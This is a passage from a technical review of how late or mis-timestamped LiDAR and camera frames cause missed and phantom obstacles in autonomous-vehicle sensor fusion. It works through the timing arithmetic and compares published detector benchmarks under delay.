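The next table applies the rule to the scan from the earlier timeline, which the LiDAR completed at 100 milliseconds. Frames normally take 30 milliseconds to arrive, the images have correct timestamps, and the tolerance is 50 milliseconds. In the two middle columns, the scan arrives 200 milliseconds late. In the last column, it arrives on time, but the LiDAR's clock has jumped 200 milliseconds ahead.

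| | No fault | Late, correct timestamp | Late, stamped on arrival | Clock 200 ms ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan captured | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Scan timestamp | 100 ms | 100 ms | 330 ms | 300 ms |
| Scan arrives | 130 ms | 330 ms | 330 ms | 130 ms |
| Image paired with it | 110 ms | 110 ms | 310 ms | 310 ms |
| Reported gap | 10 ms | 10 ms | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| True gap | 10 ms | 10 ms | 210 ms | 210 ms |
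| Both frames available | 140 ms | 330 ms | 340 ms | 340 ms |
| Age of scan then | 40 ms | 230 ms | 240 ms | 240 ms |
| Age of image then | 30 ms | 220 ms | 30 ms | 30 ms |

The reported gap is the difference between the two timestamps, and the true gap is the difference between the two capture times. Shahriar and colleagues call these reported and semantic misalignment. The software can calculate only the reported gap.

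**A late scan with a correct timestamp** still belongs with the image from 110 milliseconds. If the software waits for the scan, it gets a well-aligned pair, but both frames are more than 200 milliseconds old. If it stops waiting before the scan arrives, it drops the image.

In Autoware, the outcome depends on which sensor is late. By default, the software holds detections from the camera images for up to 500 milliseconds while it waits for LiDAR data, then discards them. It holds LiDAR data for only 50 milliseconds before proceeding without the missing images and reporting an error. A LiDAR scan that arrives 200 milliseconds late is therefore still matched with image detections. In the full 500 milliseconds, the truck from the earlier example would travel 7.5 metres.

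By default, Autoware does not publish a fused result if it has already published a newer one. This drops the result from a single late scan if the next scan's result was published first. But if every scan is late by the same amount, the results stay in order and Autoware publishes them all. The Time Sequencer in ROS's `message_filters` package has the same limitation, because it only discards messages older than one it has already delivered. A separate age check could still reject these late frames, because their timestamps are correct.

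If the late scan is stamped on arrival, at 330 milliseconds, the fusion software pairs it with the image from 310. The images from 110 and 210 milliseconds have no matching scan while the late one is on its way. If the delay persists, later scans arrive at the normal rate and are each paired with a recent image, so the software produces results as often as before.

Stamping on arrival causes little trouble until a delay occurs. Without the delay, the scan would have arrived at 130 milliseconds, and the software would have paired it with the correct image, from 110. The reported gap would have been 20 milliseconds, the same as with the delay, so an engineer who looked only at a log of reported gaps would see no difference.

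Late timestamps can enter the system at several points. Wu and colleagues note that ROS can stamp sensor data when the central computer receives it. The ROS synchronizer also has options to compare arrival times and to accept messages without timestamps. According to the documentation, users should avoid both options where possible because "the delays are unpredictable".

*Function-as-Subtask API Replacing Publish/Subscribe for OS-Native DAG Scheduling* (2025) reports that developers sometimes let a program later in the chain replace a frame's original timestamp with the time it publishes its own result. If a detector takes 100 milliseconds and does this, the sensor data behind its output appears 100 milliseconds newer than it is. The research system with the 100-millisecond tolerance avoids this by copying each image's timestamp and frame number onto every result derived from it.

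In an experiment with tolerances of 10, 30 and 50 milliseconds, replaced timestamps also made frames wait longer for a match. The wait shortened as the tolerance increased. This gives developers a reason to widen the tolerance, but doing so allows frames with larger time gaps between them to be matched.

A sensor's clock may jump when the sensor restarts or reconnects to the grandmaster after drifting. In the example, the scan arrives on time, but the jumped clock gives it a timestamp of 300 milliseconds. The scan then sits in the buffer until the image from 310 milliseconds arrives, and by then the scan is 240 milliseconds old.

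A larger jump does not necessarily produce a larger reported gap, because the software matches the scan to a different image. The table below shows what happens to the same scan as the clock error grows, provided the buffer is long enough to hold it.

| Clock error | Scan timestamp | Nearest image | Reported gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100 ms | 110 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| 40 ms | 140 ms | 110 ms | 30 ms | 10 ms |
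| 70 ms | 170 ms | 210 ms | 40 ms | 110 ms |
| 200 ms | 300 ms | 310 ms | 10 ms | 210 ms |
| 500 ms | 600 ms | 610 ms | 10 ms | 510 ms |

With an image every 100 milliseconds, the reported gap can never exceed 50 milliseconds, while the true gap grows with the clock error. The reported gap is larger for the harmless 40-millisecond error than for the 500-millisecond one. The buffer limits how large the true gap can get, but that limit can be high. In the research system mentioned above, the buffer holds 100 messages, which would cover ten seconds at ten messages a second.

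If the LiDAR's clock jumps backwards instead, the image is the stale frame. If the clock is 200 milliseconds behind, a scan captured at 500 milliseconds has a timestamp of 300, and the software pairs it with the image captured at 310 milliseconds. If the grandmaster clock jumps and all the sensors follow it together, the errors cancel and the pairs stay correct.

The same arithmetic covers both kinds of wrong timestamp. Let *e* be the error in the scan's timestamp minus the error in the image's. If *e* is larger than the tolerance *s*, any pair that the software accepts satisfies:

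|*e*| − *s* ≤ true gap ≤ |*e*| + *s*

With a timestamp error of 200 milliseconds and a tolerance of 50, the true gap between matched frames is between 150 and 250 milliseconds. Reducing the tolerance to 10 milliseconds would only narrow that range to between 190 and 210. The tolerance therefore keeps the true gap small only when the timestamps are nearly correct. Shahriar and colleagues show that such faults can also be caused deliberately.

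### Formal measures of misalignment

Engineers need to define misalignment before they can measure how much of it a fusion system can withstand. In *Sync or Sink?*, Kuhse, Holscher and colleagues (2024) proposed definitions based on a single reference time, *t*\*, at which every sensor would ideally measure the scene. A sensor's misalignment is the difference between *t*\* and its actual capture time.

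A fusion system then counts as robust if small timing errors cause only small errors in its output. Let *f* be the output for a given set of capture times, and let *L* measure the difference between two outputs. For a timing limit Δ and an error limit ε, the requirement is:

if every capture time *t*ᵢ is within Δ of *t*\*, then *L*(*f*(*t*\*, …, *t*\*), *f*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ)) ≤ ε

With Δ at 10 milliseconds and ε at half a metre, for example, a system would pass if timing errors of up to 10 milliseconds never shifted an object's detected position by more than half a metre.

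Two further definitions consider every possible reference time between the earliest and latest actual capture times. The strong definition requires the output to be close to the ideal output for all of these times, and the weak one for at least one. In the system that Kuhse and colleagues tested, LiDAR misalignment degraded the output more than camera misalignment did.

These scores are not directly comparable with the gap between two frames. If two frames are captured 210 milliseconds apart and the reference time is midway between them, their misalignment is only 105 milliseconds.

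A single reference time also causes problems when a system deliberately combines frames from different moments. *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment* (Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a camera that takes ten images a second and a LiDAR that scans five times a second. To use every image, the software averages the boxes from two successive images and combines the result with one scan. The images are 100 milliseconds apart, so even the best reference time, halfway between them, is 50 milliseconds from each. A system that works perfectly is therefore scored as 50 milliseconds misaligned. If each image can also be up to 1 millisecond early or late, the score rises to 51, which doesn't distinguish the 1-millisecond fault from the intended spacing.

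Alignment sets remove this problem by letting the designer state when each frame should be captured. Each constraint compares a frame's actual capture time with its intended one:

misalignment = actual time − (weighted sum of other frames' times + intended offset)

One constraint on the two images and the scan is that the second image should come 100 milliseconds after the first. Another is that the scan should fall midway between them. If the images are from 0 and 100 milliseconds and the scan is from 50, both constraints have a value of zero. If the scan is from 80 instead, the second constraint has a value of 30 milliseconds. In their tests, Kuhse and colleagues used the largest absolute value among the constraints as the overall score.

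These constraints are relative, because they compare the frames only with one another. A designer can also anchor them to fixed times, such as the first image at *t*\*, the scan 50 milliseconds later and the second image 100 milliseconds later. If every frame is 200 milliseconds late, the relative score is still zero, while the anchored score is 200. If each frame is instead off by a random amount of up to 100 milliseconds, the anchored score is at most 100, but the relative score can reach 200 because the errors of different frames can add up.

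Kuhse and colleagues tested both types on an 8.5-minute drive from KITTI. They gave each frame a random timing error of up to 25 milliseconds, shifted all later frames by another 10 milliseconds every 30 seconds, and interpolated the missing in-between frames. Position errors measured against the original, unshifted data correlated strongly with the anchored score (0.81) and not at all with the relative one. Errors measured against correctly aligned data from the shifted times had a correlation of 0.09 with the anchored score and 0.38 with the relative one. Because each score correlated better with a different error, a driving system needs both kinds of constraint.

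Both types of score require the actual capture times, which were known in these tests, but a car's software has only the timestamps. Suppose a designer specifies that each scan should come 10 milliseconds before its image. The scan from the clock that jumped has a timestamp of 300 milliseconds and its image has one of 310, so the calculated misalignment is zero, although the true value is 200 milliseconds.

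## Why one delay both hides obstacles and invents them

If a scan that is 240 milliseconds old passes the timestamp check, the software treats the positions of objects 240 milliseconds ago as current. This delay explains both the missed truck and the phantom vehicle that Shahriar and colleagues produced in simulation. The worked examples below are calculated from simple geometry with round numbers, not measured.

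### The shift in time

Let τ be the age of the frame when the software uses it, and suppose another vehicle occupies the car's path from time *t*₁ to time *t*₂. Late data show the vehicle there from *t*₁ + τ to *t*₂ + τ, so the path looks clear for τ seconds after the vehicle enters it and blocked for τ seconds after the vehicle leaves.

If a car 4.5 metres long crosses ahead at 15 metres per second, a frame that is 0.3 seconds old shows it 4.5 metres, or one car length, behind its true position. If the path is 2 metres wide, the crossing car travels 6.5 metres between first touching it and leaving it, which takes 0.43 seconds.

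| Time since the crossing car entered the path | Actual path | Path in the late data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.30 s | Blocked | Clear | Missed obstacle |
| 0.30 to 0.43 s | Blocked | Blocked | Correct, but the position is wrong |
| 0.43 to 0.73 s | Clear | Blocked | Phantom obstacle |
| After 0.73 s | Clear | Clear | Correct |

With a 0.5-second delay, the path would look clear during the whole crossing and then blocked from 0.50 to 0.93 seconds, after the car has gone. Each error lasts as long as the delay τ or the crossing, whichever is shorter.

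This assumes a constant delay. If the delay grows during the crossing, the phantom lasts longer than the miss. If the sensor stream freezes while the crossing car is in the path, the phantom stays until a new frame arrives.

Predicting the crossing car's movement does not remove the shift if the software has the wrong age for the frame. Even if the speed is right, the prediction starts from the car's old position, so it shows the car entering and leaving the path 0.3 seconds too late. The planner then overestimates the time available to pass in front of the car by 0.3 seconds, or waits 0.3 seconds longer than necessary to pass behind it.

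*LAVQA* (2025), a study of driving decisions shared between people and software, shows how latency delays estimates of collision risk. In a merge, the estimated risk began to rise 120 milliseconds late with a latency of 100 milliseconds, and 480 milliseconds late with a latency of 400 milliseconds. The delay can be much longer than the latency. In a right turn, a latency of 200 milliseconds delayed the first sign of risk by 410 milliseconds. With a latency of 300 milliseconds or more, the estimate did not reach the danger threshold before the collision.

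Yang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Fresh, Not Full*, counted phantoms on a larger scale. They used recordings from CooperScene, in which vehicles share LiDAR data by radio and a full set of messages takes 893 milliseconds to arrive. In one case, a vehicle moved 5.6 metres in 0.8 seconds. The late data left a false box at its old position, and no detection overlapped the real vehicle. Across the test set, the late messages led to 9,899 false detections within 2 metres of where a vehicle had recently been, compared with 467 without the delay. The same mechanism applies to late data from a car's own sensors, but the counts do not, because the receiving vehicle combined these messages with its own current scan.

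A stale frame can also be missing an object. *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (2026) points out that old data and the current scene can differ in what objects are present, where they are, and which are hidden. In the earlier example of the truck behind the parked van, the truck isn't in the old frame, so the software can't correct its position.

### What the two errors cost

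The missed and phantom periods are equally long when the delay is constant, but their consequences differ. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures a phantom by the speed the car loses needlessly and a miss by the braking it still needs. For a stationary obstacle at distance *R*, a car at speed *v* whose brakes respond after *t* seconds needs a deceleration of:

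*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *vt*))

At 15 metres per second, with an obstacle 30 metres ahead and a response time of 0.3 seconds, the car must decelerate at 4.4 metres per second squared to stop in time. If the obstacle is a phantom and the car brakes for 0.3 seconds, it loses about 1.3 metres per second, or 5 km/h. If the obstacle is real but the software misses it for another 0.3 seconds, the required deceleration rises to 5.4, which is still manageable on a dry road. With the obstacle 18 metres away, the same miss raises the required deceleration from 8.3 to 12.5, more than ordinary tyres can provide. The 5 km/h figure does not include the risk that a following driver fails to react in time.

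*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated an attack that hid the vehicle ahead from the perception data for more than 0.4 seconds, and the car crashed in 27.3% of highway runs. Braking began an average of 0.6 seconds late, partly because the controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared. The result indicates how long a miss can safely last, but it doesn't show how often late frames cause one, because the misses came from an attack.

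*Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions* (2025) withheld sensor updates for half a second from a simulated car travelling at 50 km/h. The car covered 7.0 metres before it began to brake, and it entered the junction and collided.

*Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios* (2024) reports that sensing delay made collisions more likely when another vehicle cut in ahead of a car using adaptive cruise control. Anticipating the cut-in by 0.3 seconds cancelled a 0.3-second delay in responding to that vehicle, but not the delay in responding to the vehicle originally in front.

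### Displacement from relative motion

The size of the position error depends on how fast the distance between the car and the object is changing:

error in distance = closing speed × τ

If two cars approach each other at 50 km/h each, they close at 27.8 metres per second. A frame 0.5 seconds old overstates the distance between them by 13.9 metres. When 60 metres remain, the frame shows 73.9. At that speed the cars would meet in 2.2 seconds, but the time calculated from the frame is 2.7.

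Half of that error comes from the car's own movement. Unless the software corrects for this movement, it also puts parked cars and walls in the wrong place. The table gives the errors for a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with an uncorrected frame 0.2 seconds old.

| Object | Change in distance | Position in the late frame |
|---|---|---|
| Parked car ahead | Closing at 20 m/s | 4 m too far away |
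| Oncoming car at 20 m/s | Closing at 40 m/s | 8 m too far away |
| Car ahead at 20 m/s | None | Correct |
| Car ahead at 25 m/s | Opening at 5 m/s | 1 m too close |
| Car approaching from behind at 30 m/s | Closing at 10 m/s | 2 m too far away |

A stale frame makes approaching objects appear too far away, which can lead the car to brake late or change lanes into a gap that is too small. It can also cause needless braking, because objects that are moving away appear too close. Correcting for the car's own motion puts fixed objects back in place, but as Wang and colleagues note, it does not account for the movement of other vehicles.

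The error is hard to see in a single scan. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) recorded a car with a roadside scanner at 10, 30 and 50 km/h. The distance the car moved between scans grew almost exactly in proportion to its speed, but the number of points on it followed nearly the same pattern at every speed, and its outline was no more stretched at higher speeds. A fast car therefore looks much like a slow one in a single scan, even though its position goes out of date five times as quickly at 50 km/h as at 10 km/h.

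A displaced object can also be the result of poor calibration. *Evaluating Roadside Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) separates the two causes by driving a test vehicle past the sensor at the same speed in opposite directions. A fixed position error *e* stays the same in both runs, while the error from latency changes sign:

- error when driving forwards along the axis = *e* − *v*τ
- error when driving the other way = *e* + *v*τ

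If the error at 10 metres per second is −1.5 metres in one direction and +2.5 metres in the other, the difference of 4 metres equals 2vτ, where v is the speed and τ is the latency. The latency is therefore 0.2 seconds, and the fixed error is the average of the two errors, 0.5 metres. A car in traffic cannot repeat a drive in reverse to find out whether its error comes from latency or is fixed.

### Displacement in a turn

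When the car turns, an uncorrected late frame puts objects in the wrong direction as well as at the wrong distance. For an object at distance *r* and a turning rate ω in radians per second:

sideways displacement ≈ *r* × ω × τ

A car rounding a bend with a 15-metre radius at 19 km/h turns at about 20 degrees per second. In 0.2 seconds it turns 4 degrees, which shifts the apparent position of an object 30 metres away by about 2.1 metres, more than the width of most cars. At 60 metres, the shift is 4.2 metres. The shift caused by turning therefore grows with distance, whereas straight-line movement shifts all fixed objects equally.

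In a turn, a stale frame always displaces objects towards the inside of the bend. When the car turns left, its rotation moves objects to the right in its field of view, but the frame still shows them in their old directions, so they appear too far left. A car parked on the outside of the bend can appear in the lane as a phantom obstacle, while a pedestrian in the lane can appear to be standing beyond its inner edge.

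Lane changes involve much less turning. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports that human drivers' peak turning rate during lane changes averaged 1.4 degrees per second on local roads and 0.6 on highways. With the same 0.2-second delay, an object 30 metres away would appear only 15 centimetres out of place on local roads and 6 centimetres on highways.

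### When displacement counts as a miss

In detection tests, a displaced object counts as missed once its box no longer overlaps the true box by enough. For a box shifted by *d* along a car of length *L*, the overlap is (*L* − *d*) / (*L* + *d*), as before. The largest shift that still passes a required overlap *q* is therefore:

*d* = *L*(1 − *q*) / (1 + *q*)

The detected box for a car 4.5 metres long falls below an overlap threshold of 0.7 after a lengthwise shift of 0.79 metres. At about 29 km/h, the car covers that distance in 100 milliseconds, or one frame of a LiDAR that scans ten times a second. For a sideways shift, the calculation uses the object's width instead of its length.

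| Object and direction of shift | Size in that direction | Required overlap | Largest shift | Speed that causes it in 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, lengthwise | 4.5 m | 0.7 | 0.79 m | 29 km/h |
| Car, lengthwise | 4.5 m | 0.5 | 1.50 m | 54 km/h |
| Car, sideways | 1.8 m | 0.7 | 0.32 m | 11 km/h |
| Truck, lengthwise | 12 m | 0.7 | 2.12 m | 76 km/h |
| Pedestrian | 0.7 m | 0.5 | 0.23 m | 8 km/h |

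A pedestrian at walking pace is still within the limit after 100 milliseconds. But the pedestrian's box is outside the limit after 17 milliseconds if the car is moving at 50 km/h and the software does not correct for that motion. Fan and colleagues suspect that misaligned data affects small objects more, because training on late frames helped their detector more with pedestrians than with cars.

Real boxes are never perfect, so they fail sooner than the table suggests. If a car's box is already half a metre too far back, its overlap is 0.8. It fails the 0.7 threshold if it slips another 0.29 metres back, and a car moving at about 11 km/h covers that distance in 100 milliseconds.

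A short delay appears much more harmful at a strict overlap threshold than at a loose one. KITTI measures overlap both on the ground and in three dimensions, according to *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025), and the formula above gives the same result for both. Yang and colleagues used ground overlap to score their late messages on a validation set. One frame of delay lowered average precision by 5.3 points at a threshold of 0.7 but only 1.5 points at 0.5. After eight frames, the losses were 14.4 points at 0.7 and 17.8 at 0.5, because many boxes had moved far enough to fail both thresholds.

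A car may still react to an obstacle that a test counts as missed. If a truck 60 metres ahead appears 0.8 metres out of place, the car still brakes for it. *Contour Errors* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2025) compared boxes by the corners nearest to the self-driving car, which matter most for avoiding a collision. In ordinary tracking results from nuScenes, the 0.7 overlap rule rejected 47% of the car matches and 75% of the pedestrian matches that passed this corner test. But the corner test's limit for cars was a generous 2.5 metres, and an error of that size can matter at close range.

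Centre-distance scoring can instead be too lenient. A car detected 1.9 metres to one side of its true position still counts as a match under the 2-metre and 4-metre limits in nuScenes, even though it may appear in the wrong lane. The benchmark reports the average position error of matched boxes separately, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains, so a reader who looks only at mAP can overlook this error.

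### When delay does little harm

Delay causes little displacement when the distances between the car and the objects around it barely change, as in a queue or when following a vehicle at a steady speed. In the data used by Yang and colleagues, 72% of the labelled objects were moving at less than 2 metres per second, which is less than 20 centimetres in 100 milliseconds. Average scores over all objects can therefore hide large losses among the faster ones.

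A larger displacement can also be harmless if the object stays clear of the car's path. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), hiding or inventing the first of three crossing vehicles raised the odds of an accident about sixfold, while doing so with the third reduced them to about a quarter. The same simulations included a delay between two stages of the driving software. A delay of 20 simulation cycles had no significant effect on accidents, but 40 cycles tripled the odds. Even the shorter delay reduced the smallest distance to another vehicle by 0.95 metres, so the car may have lost much of its safety margin even when it didn't crash.

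Displacement grows steadily with delay, but collisions can increase suddenly when the delay uses up the safety margin. In Weng and Yun's simulations, collisions rose sharply once the added delay reached 150 milliseconds.

Current data from another source can limit the damage. *CoMET* (Sun, Huang and Cao, 2026) combined a car's own current detections with late ones from a roadside LiDAR. When the roadside detections were well positioned, a delay of 400 milliseconds lowered average precision by only 2.3 points, from 70.6 to 68.3. Errors in estimating the relative position of the car and the roadside unit lowered it more, by 6.3 points on average.

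The delay a car can tolerate also differs between its sensors. In *Zhuyi*, Hsiao, Hari and colleagues (2022) ran NVIDIA's driving software through nine simulated scenarios at different camera processing rates. Five scenarios needed less than one frame per second to avoid a collision, including one in which the car followed another at 70 mph from 50 metres behind. The most demanding scenario needed six. In it, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary obstacle, and the self-driving car, travelling at 40 mph with traffic on both sides, could only brake. At 20 mph, two frames per second were enough.

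Hsiao and colleagues also calculated the longest safe delay for each camera. In the demanding scenario, it fell to 167 milliseconds for the front camera but stayed at 500 or more for the side cameras. In another scenario, with no vehicles beside the car, it was 1,000 milliseconds for the side cameras. These limits depend on the vehicles the software has already detected, and the method does not yet account for hidden or undetected ones. If a vehicle pulls alongside, the safe delay for that side's camera shortens, but if the images arrive a second late, the software cannot detect the vehicle until at least a second after it appears.

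## What late frames do to object detection

To measure how a late frame affects detection, researchers give a trained detector the current frame from one sensor and an older frame from the other, both from a public driving recording, and score the boxes it draws. They do not retrain the detector for the mismatch. The results range from almost no loss of accuracy to almost no correct detections, depending on the detector, which sensor is late and how the boxes are scored.

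### One late frame

Shahriar and colleagues tested two detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data, delaying the camera, the LiDAR or both by up to five frames. They ran MVXNet on KITTI and BEVFusion on nuScenes. MVXNet projects the laser points onto the image and fuses the two sensors' features in small cells of space called voxels. BEVFusion, which Autoware and other driving systems use, converts the data from both sensors into a map seen from above and combines it there.

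| Detector and object | mAP with no delay | mAP with LiDAR one frame late | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, cars | 84.1 | 9.7 | 88.5% |
| MVXNet, pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 | 60.9% |
| MVXNet, cyclists | 73.2 | 32.9 | 55.1% |
| BEVFusion, cars | 88.8 | 30.5 | 65.6% |
| BEVFusion, pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 | 35.1% |
| BEVFusion, motorcycles | 75.9 | 46.6 | 38.6% |

A late image did far less harm. MVXNet's scores hardly changed even when the camera was five frames late. BEVFusion lost 7.4% of its car score with the camera one frame late, and little more with longer delays.

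A score of 9.7 does not mean that MVXNet placed only a tenth of the cars correctly. A misplaced box lowers both recall and precision, so mAP falls faster than the share of correct boxes. Suppose a detector draws one box per car, and a share *p* of the boxes still match, spread evenly over all confidence scores. As the user lowers the confidence threshold, recall rises from 0 to *p* while precision stays at *p*. The area under the curve is then:

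average precision ≈ *p* × *p* = *p*²

By this estimate, about 31% of the boxes still match at a score of 9.7%. The loss is severe, but smaller than the drop in mAP suggests.

When both sensors were one frame late, BEVFusion's car score fell to 9.6, well below the 30.5 it reached with only the LiDAR late. Because both frames were equally late, they matched each other and gave the detector a consistent but outdated picture of the scene. The detector probably drew most of its boxes where the cars had been, and the test compared them with the cars' current positions. The low score therefore reflects the age of the data rather than a conflict between the sensors, although Shahriar and colleagues describe it as a compounding effect.

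When only the LiDAR was late, the current camera image apparently accounted for about 21 points of the score. This would also explain why the score barely changed as the LiDAR delay grew from one frame to five. If most of the remaining correct boxes depended on the camera, the scan's age would have made little difference.

### Why a late scan usually does more harm

LiDAR measures distance directly and a camera does not, so a detector trained on both learns to take positions mainly from the laser points. The image helps it recognise what the points belong to. If the image is late, some points on a car may be paired with the colours of the road behind it, but the points still lie on the car. If the scan is late, the points lie where the car used to be. To pass the test, the detector must then place a three-dimensional box to within about a metre, which is hard to do from the image alone.

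Kuhse and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2024: their detector was moderately robust to misaligned images but especially sensitive to misaligned scans.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) simulated sensors that get stuck and repeat an old frame. As the share of stuck frames rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell in proportion, whether the stuck frames were scattered or consecutive. TransFusion handled stuck images well but lost accuracy faster than the other fusion detectors as the share of stuck LiDAR scans rose. Because the loss is proportional, average accuracy over a whole drive can look acceptable when only a few frames are stuck, even though detection during those frames is as poor as in the worst test.

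Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried a longer delay in *SoK*, a review of attacks on vehicle sensors. They ran BEVFusion on a single nuScenes scene with the LiDAR one second late. The detector misplaced several boxes and missed a vehicle only 10 metres ahead. This demonstration does not show how often such a miss would occur, because it used only one scene. They chose a long delay because earlier tests mostly stayed below half a second, while some attacks that slow a detector can delay its results by more than eight seconds.

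In the next experiment, however, a late image degraded the performance of two of the four detectors as much as a late scan did.

### Four ways to combine the sensors

Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, asked whether the design of the fusion software affects how well it copes with delay. They chose one detector for each of four designs:

- VirConv-L uses early fusion, which combines the sensors' raw data.
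- EPNet uses deep fusion, which combines features that the software has already extracted from each sensor.
- CLOCs uses late fusion, which combines finished proposals for objects from two separate detectors.
- Frustum ConvNet works in stages. It finds objects in the image, then searches for them among the laser points that lie in those directions.

The test data came from four KITTI drives. In the first, the car followed a line of traffic through a city at about 50 km/h while other cars approached in the next lane. In the second, it made a long left turn at about 30 km/h past parked cars. In the third, the car and the oncoming traffic each travelled at about 100 km/h on a highway. In the fourth, the car drove past parked cars in a residential area at less than 30 km/h.

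The researchers used five frames a second and delayed one sensor at a time by 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 milliseconds. A detection counted if its overlap with the true box exceeded 50%. The software created the delays by changing lists of frame numbers while the detectors ran, according to *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks (Artifact)* by Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues.

The table shows recall, the share of real cars that the detector found, averaged over the four drives.

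| Detector | No delay | Camera 200 ms late | LiDAR 200 ms late | Camera 1,600 ms late | LiDAR 1,600 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirConv-L | 90% | 86% | 82% | 85% | 79% |
| EPNet | 94% | 87% | 10% | 76% | 5% |
| CLOCs | 92% | 9% | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Frustum ConvNet | 76% | 11% | 12% | 5% | 5% |

Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that LiDAR delay does more harm overall, but most of that difference comes from EPNet. For CLOCs and Frustum ConvNet, it hardly mattered which sensor was late. This makes sense for Frustum ConvNet because a late image sends the search in the wrong direction, and the software can then ignore the LiDAR points on the car even when the scan is current.

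The result for CLOCs is harder to explain. Its three-dimensional proposals come from the LiDAR, so they should still be in the right place when the scan is current. CLOCs may have favoured the proposals that best fitted the old image. The losses would also be equal if the scoring had used ground-truth boxes from the time the late image was captured.

On the city drive, recall for the three fragile detectors stayed between 18% and 25% when the LiDAR was 200 to 800 milliseconds late, and fell below 10% only at 1,600 milliseconds. This is probably because the cars ahead were moving at about the same speed as the test car. Their distance from it changed little in 800 milliseconds, so even an old scan showed them in roughly the right place.

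Finkenzeller and colleagues expected the most harm in the city and left-turn drives, which they rated as the most dynamic, but the results did not follow that pattern. They suggest that the drives may have been too similar, and that their rating may also have been unsuitable because it measured how far objects moved across the image. On the highway, the test car and an oncoming car come 11 metres closer in 200 milliseconds. If the oncoming car is far away, it hardly moves in the image, but a scan that old places it more than two car lengths from its true position. The highway was rated low, yet CLOCs' recall there fell from 87% to zero.

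### Missing or out of place

A detector can fail to find a car in two ways. It may draw no box, or it may draw one too far from the car to count. Recall is the same in both cases, and Finkenzeller and colleagues point out that an overlap of zero does not prove that the detector saw nothing. Their figures for precision, the share of boxes that match a real car, help to separate the two. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of boxes drawn for each real car:

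(matched cars / real cars) ÷ (matched boxes / all boxes) = all boxes / real cars

If the cars had disappeared from the output, this number would have fallen along with recall. The next table applies the formula to the city drive.

| Detector | LiDAR delay | Recall | Precision | Boxes per real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirConv-L | None | 83% | 95% | 0.87 |
| VirConv-L | 200 ms | 76% | 88% | 0.86 |
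| EPNet | None | 89% | 77% | 1.16 |
| EPNet | 200 ms | 23% | 16% | 1.44 |
| CLOCs | None | 84% | 97% | 0.87 |
| CLOCs | 200 ms | 20% | 25% | 0.80 |
| Frustum ConvNet | None | 67% | 98% | 0.68 |
| Frustum ConvNet | 200 ms | 21% | 48% | 0.44 |

CLOCs produced almost as many boxes as before, but three quarters of them were in the wrong place. EPNet produced more boxes than before. Only Frustum ConvNet lost many of its boxes, about a third. So most of the "missed" cars in this test probably still had a box, but in an old position. A self-driving car could still brake for some of these misplaced boxes.

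In one example from Shahriar and colleagues, when the LiDAR was five frames late, MVXNet drew boxes shifted towards the objects' past positions and missed some objects.

Late frames can also make a detector report obstacles that aren't there, which can cause phantom braking even if it still finds most of the real cars. These false detections lower precision but not recall. On the highway, a camera delay of 200 milliseconds lowered EPNet's recall only from 94% to 85%, but its precision fell from 75% to 32%, or about two false boxes for every correct one. With the LiDAR 1,600 milliseconds late, VirConv-L still found 66% of the cars on the highway, but more than half of its boxes were false.

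### The dispute over early fusion

Finkenzeller and colleagues attribute VirConv-L's good results to early fusion. They argue that a network receiving raw data from both sensors can use one to compensate for the other. Late and multi-stage designs first process each sensor's data separately, and if a delay spoils one of those results, the fusion step cannot go back to the original data.

But Shahriar and colleagues also classify MVXNet as early fusion, and a LiDAR delay of only 100 milliseconds made it fail almost completely at detecting cars. Stricter scoring might explain part of the contrast, because KITTI normally requires 70% overlap for cars, while Finkenzeller and colleagues required 50%. It cannot explain all of it, though, because VirConv-L still found 85% of the cars in the left turn with the LiDAR 1,600 milliseconds late. The test car travels about 13 metres in that time, so the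 late scan cannot have supplied the correct positions.

The detector MVXNet attaches image features to the laser data, so an object's position still comes from the scan. The other detector, VirConv-L, also adds "virtual points", extra three-dimensional points that another network creates by estimating the distance to each pixel. These points can show a car's current position even if the laser scan is old.

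This may have made the test too easy for VirConv-L. The network that creates virtual points normally uses both the image and the laser scan. If it created the points in advance from matching frames, they contained current laser measurements even when the test delayed the original scan. In a real car, the virtual points would have to come from the late scan too.

Late fusion can also do much better than CLOCs did. In 2026, Kuhse and colleagues tested a pipeline based on Autoware's fusion method. One network draws three-dimensional boxes from the LiDAR scan, another draws two-dimensional boxes on two camera images, and the pipeline keeps the three-dimensional boxes that match those on the images. They shifted each frame in 155 KITTI drives in time by a random amount up to a set limit. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 83% with a limit of 100 milliseconds, 76% with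 200 and 65% with 600.

These scores are much higher than those of CLOCs, but the test was easier. The shifts were random, so many frames were late by less than the limit or not at all. With a limit of 100 milliseconds and a frame every 100 milliseconds, a scan had about a one-in-three chance of being on time. Kuhse and colleagues also compared the results with the pipeline's own output for correctly timed frames, not with boxes drawn by people, so a car that the pipeline always missed did not lower the score.

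That method of comparison can also exaggerate the effect of delay. On one long drive, timing errors of at most 25 milliseconds lowered the F1 score to 83%, even though the average position error was only 12 centimetres. Such a small displacement should rarely cause a miss, so some of the loss probably arose because detectors give slightly different results for nearly identical frames.

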